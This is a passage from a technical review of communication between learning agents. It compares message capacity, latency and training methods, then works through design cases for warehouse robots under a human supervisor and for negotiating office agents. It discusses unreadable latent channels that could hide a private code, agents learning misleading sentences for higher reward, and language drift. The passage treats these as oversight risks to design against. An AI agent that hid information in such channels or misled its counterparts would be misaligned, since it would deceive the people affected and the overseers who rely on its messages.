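The fixed code was a rule with four symbols, as Zhang acknowledges, and had none of the flexibility of a human language. At most, the results suggest that this rule slowed learning in this task. The 2020 clip-art game is better evidence that readable messages can reduce reward, because its agents were highly successful and its speakers used actual English.

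A better version of Zhang's experiment would use a task that requires communication and train the agents until they stop improving. It would then test copies of those agents with their own code, a human-like code or no messages, and give all the copies the same amount of time to adapt.

### Bits sent and bits used

A message vector of 256 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, takes 256 × 32 = 8,192 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a message of 12 tokens needs at most about 187 bits. The vector is about 44 times as large. Even sending the sentence as plain text, with 60 characters of 8 bits each, takes only 480 bits.

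LAMARL's messages are even smaller, averaging 1.19 words from vocabularies of up to 11 words, or about 4 bits. The ungrounded agents in the same study sent two numbers per message, which take 64 bits at the same precision.

These figures are capacities, the most information a message could carry, and a message may carry less. In the pursuit task, the prey is in one of 25 cells, so a message can convey at most log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits about its position, whether the agent sends a word or 256 numbers. Complexity, as Tucker and colleagues define it, can't exceed the capacity of the message or the amount of variation in what the speaker observes.

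*Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2020) found that codes learned with common training methods carried nearly as little information as the task allowed. This is compatible with the very long messages that Chaabouni and colleagues observed. A message of 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40 can carry 160 bits, but their speaker had only 1,000 possible inputs, so its messages carried no more than 10 bits on average.

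A narrow channel is still easier to oversee, because it leaves less unused capacity for a private code.

### Why short text can arrive late

A language model has to finish each token before starting the next. Suppose a large model takes 20 milliseconds per token, a small network takes 1 millisecond to produce its whole vector, and the agents share a connection of 1 megabit per second.

| Message | Time to produce | Time to send | Total |
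|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens of text | 240 ms | 0.2 ms | 240.2 ms |
| 256 numbers | 1 ms | 8.2 ms | 9.2 ms |

The vector arrives 26 times sooner, even though it is 44 times as large. Text is faster only if the connection is slower than about 33 kilobits per second, as underwater connections may be. The receiving model also needs time to process the text, which the table leaves out.

The delay comes from the size of the model and the number of tokens. LAMARL's small networks also generate words, but only one or two, and they don't need a large model.

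The computation needed for training varies just as much. Li and colleagues trained their LangGround agents in 1.5 to 4 hours on a single computer with a 14-core processor. GPT-4 generated its examples only once, whereas a team that writes its messages with a large model has to run that model for every message.

### The methods compared

In the table, "low" computation means roughly the amount needed for a small network that trains within hours on one computer. "High" means training a large language model or running one for every message.

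| Method | Human data | Computation in training | Computation in use | Language range | New partners | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with human labels | Names or thousands of captions | Low | Low | What the labels cover | Better after training with many partners | Unlabelled words get private meanings |
| LangGround | None collected from people, about 1,900–2,550 LLM messages | Low, after an LLM writes the examples | Low | Stored sentences | Mixed results with GPT-4 | A fluent translation is wrong or incomplete |
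| LAMARL | Rules written by the designer | Low | Low | 6–11 words per task | Good with agents from other runs | The rules omit something important |
| VQ-VIB | None for the code, named pictures for translation | Low | Low | Single tokens or short combinations | Tested only with simulated English speakers | Human-like categories have no human names |
| Translation after training | Human play, captions or separate text | Low to moderate, repeated for each new code | Low to moderate | Whatever the translator can express | Need the translator | A fluent sentence has the wrong meaning |
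| Reranking | Captions or a pretrained model | Low for the selector | High, with many candidates per message | Sentences the base model proposes | Good with people in the clip-art game | No candidate contains the useful detail |
| Reward training of a language model | Pretraining, often with extra human examples | High | High | Broad | Good in some studies, poor in others | Language drift |
| LLMs that write text without further training | Pretraining only | None | High | Broad | Can be anyone who knows the language | Messages don't match facts or actions |
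| Latent messages | None beyond pretraining | None to moderate | Usually less than text | Not readable | Usually need the same model or a converter | Nobody can check the content |

The evidence behind these rows differs too much to rank the methods. For example, human listeners tested the reranker, while LangGround's unfamiliar partner was another language model. A designer can still rule out some methods. Latent messages and one-off private codes are unsuitable for unknown partners, and text from a large model is too slow if each message has to arrive within a few hundredths of a second.

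### A fast robot team with a human supervisor

Suppose six robots move goods through a warehouse at two metres per second. Each sends ten messages per second, and one person watches them all. The large model from the timing example would be too slow for avoiding collisions, because a robot would travel almost half a metre before its 12-token message was complete.

A small language like LAMARL's is the best starting point, because the important facts are easy to list. The robots could send messages such as "aisle 4 blocked" or "turning left" to both the supervisor and the other robots. A program can easily produce the training descriptions from the simulator. The designer should include intentions as well as observations, since the other robots can't tell from a robot's position alone where it will go next.

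Agents can send readable messages faster than a person can read them. Even at LAMARL's average of 1.19 words per message, the team would send about 71 words per second, while a person reads about four. The supervisor's screen should therefore show only changes that require a decision, while the log keeps everything. In the junction trial by Karten and colleagues, people also did better when the agents sent fewer messages.

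Words may be too coarse for some data, such as a detailed map of free space. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) describes a way to train compact messages for such data. The training rewards messages that help predict what the receiver will observe next and penalizes the number of bits. It requires no human labels, but the messages are not readable.

If the robots need an unreadable channel as well as words, the designer should keep it as narrow as the task allows and measure what it adds. The designer can do this by training a team that has only the words and comparing its speed and collision rate with those of a team that has both. If the difference is small, the unreadable channel isn't worth keeping. If it is large, the supervisor should know that the words explain only part of what the robots do.

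The supervisor's commands can use the same vocabulary, and the designer should test them with people who have never worked with the robots. The stop command should bypass the learned language and cut power to the motors directly, because further training could change how a robot responds to a word.

### Office agents that negotiate in text

Suppose two companies use agents to agree on the price and delivery date of office chairs. The agents come from different suppliers and have never interacted, employees have to approve the contract, and a delay of several seconds doesn't matter. LLMs that write ordinary text suit this case because the range of topics is too broad for a fixed vocabulary and the employees couldn't read latent messages.

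The trade-off is different here because the agents don't share a reward. If the buyer would pay up to €120 per chair and the seller would accept €90, an informativeness term that rewarded full disclosure would push the buyer to reveal the €120. The seller could then ask for €119. The buyer's agent should be allowed to keep its limit private, but it should not lie about that limit, and its offers have to be clear.

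Like CICERO, the agent should plan its offer before it writes a message. A separate check should then extract the price, quantity and date from the text and compare them with the planned offer. A mismatch in any of them should block the message, even if it sounds natural.

Both sides can confirm the agreed terms in a short form, and the ordering system should accept only that form. This gives the contract a fixed meaning while leaving the conversation flexible. Otherwise, the contract could depend on how an agent interprets "Deal", which Lewis and colleagues' agents said before making a counter-offer.

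If a company later wants to train its agent on the prices it achieves, it would be safer to begin with reranking. The selector can still learn to choose misleading sentences if they earn more, so it should also reject statements that contradict the company's records. If the company trains the model's weights, it should use partners that don't learn at the same time and have people read new negotiations before each release. Those readers should state what they think the parties agreed, so the company can compare their answers with the confirmed form.
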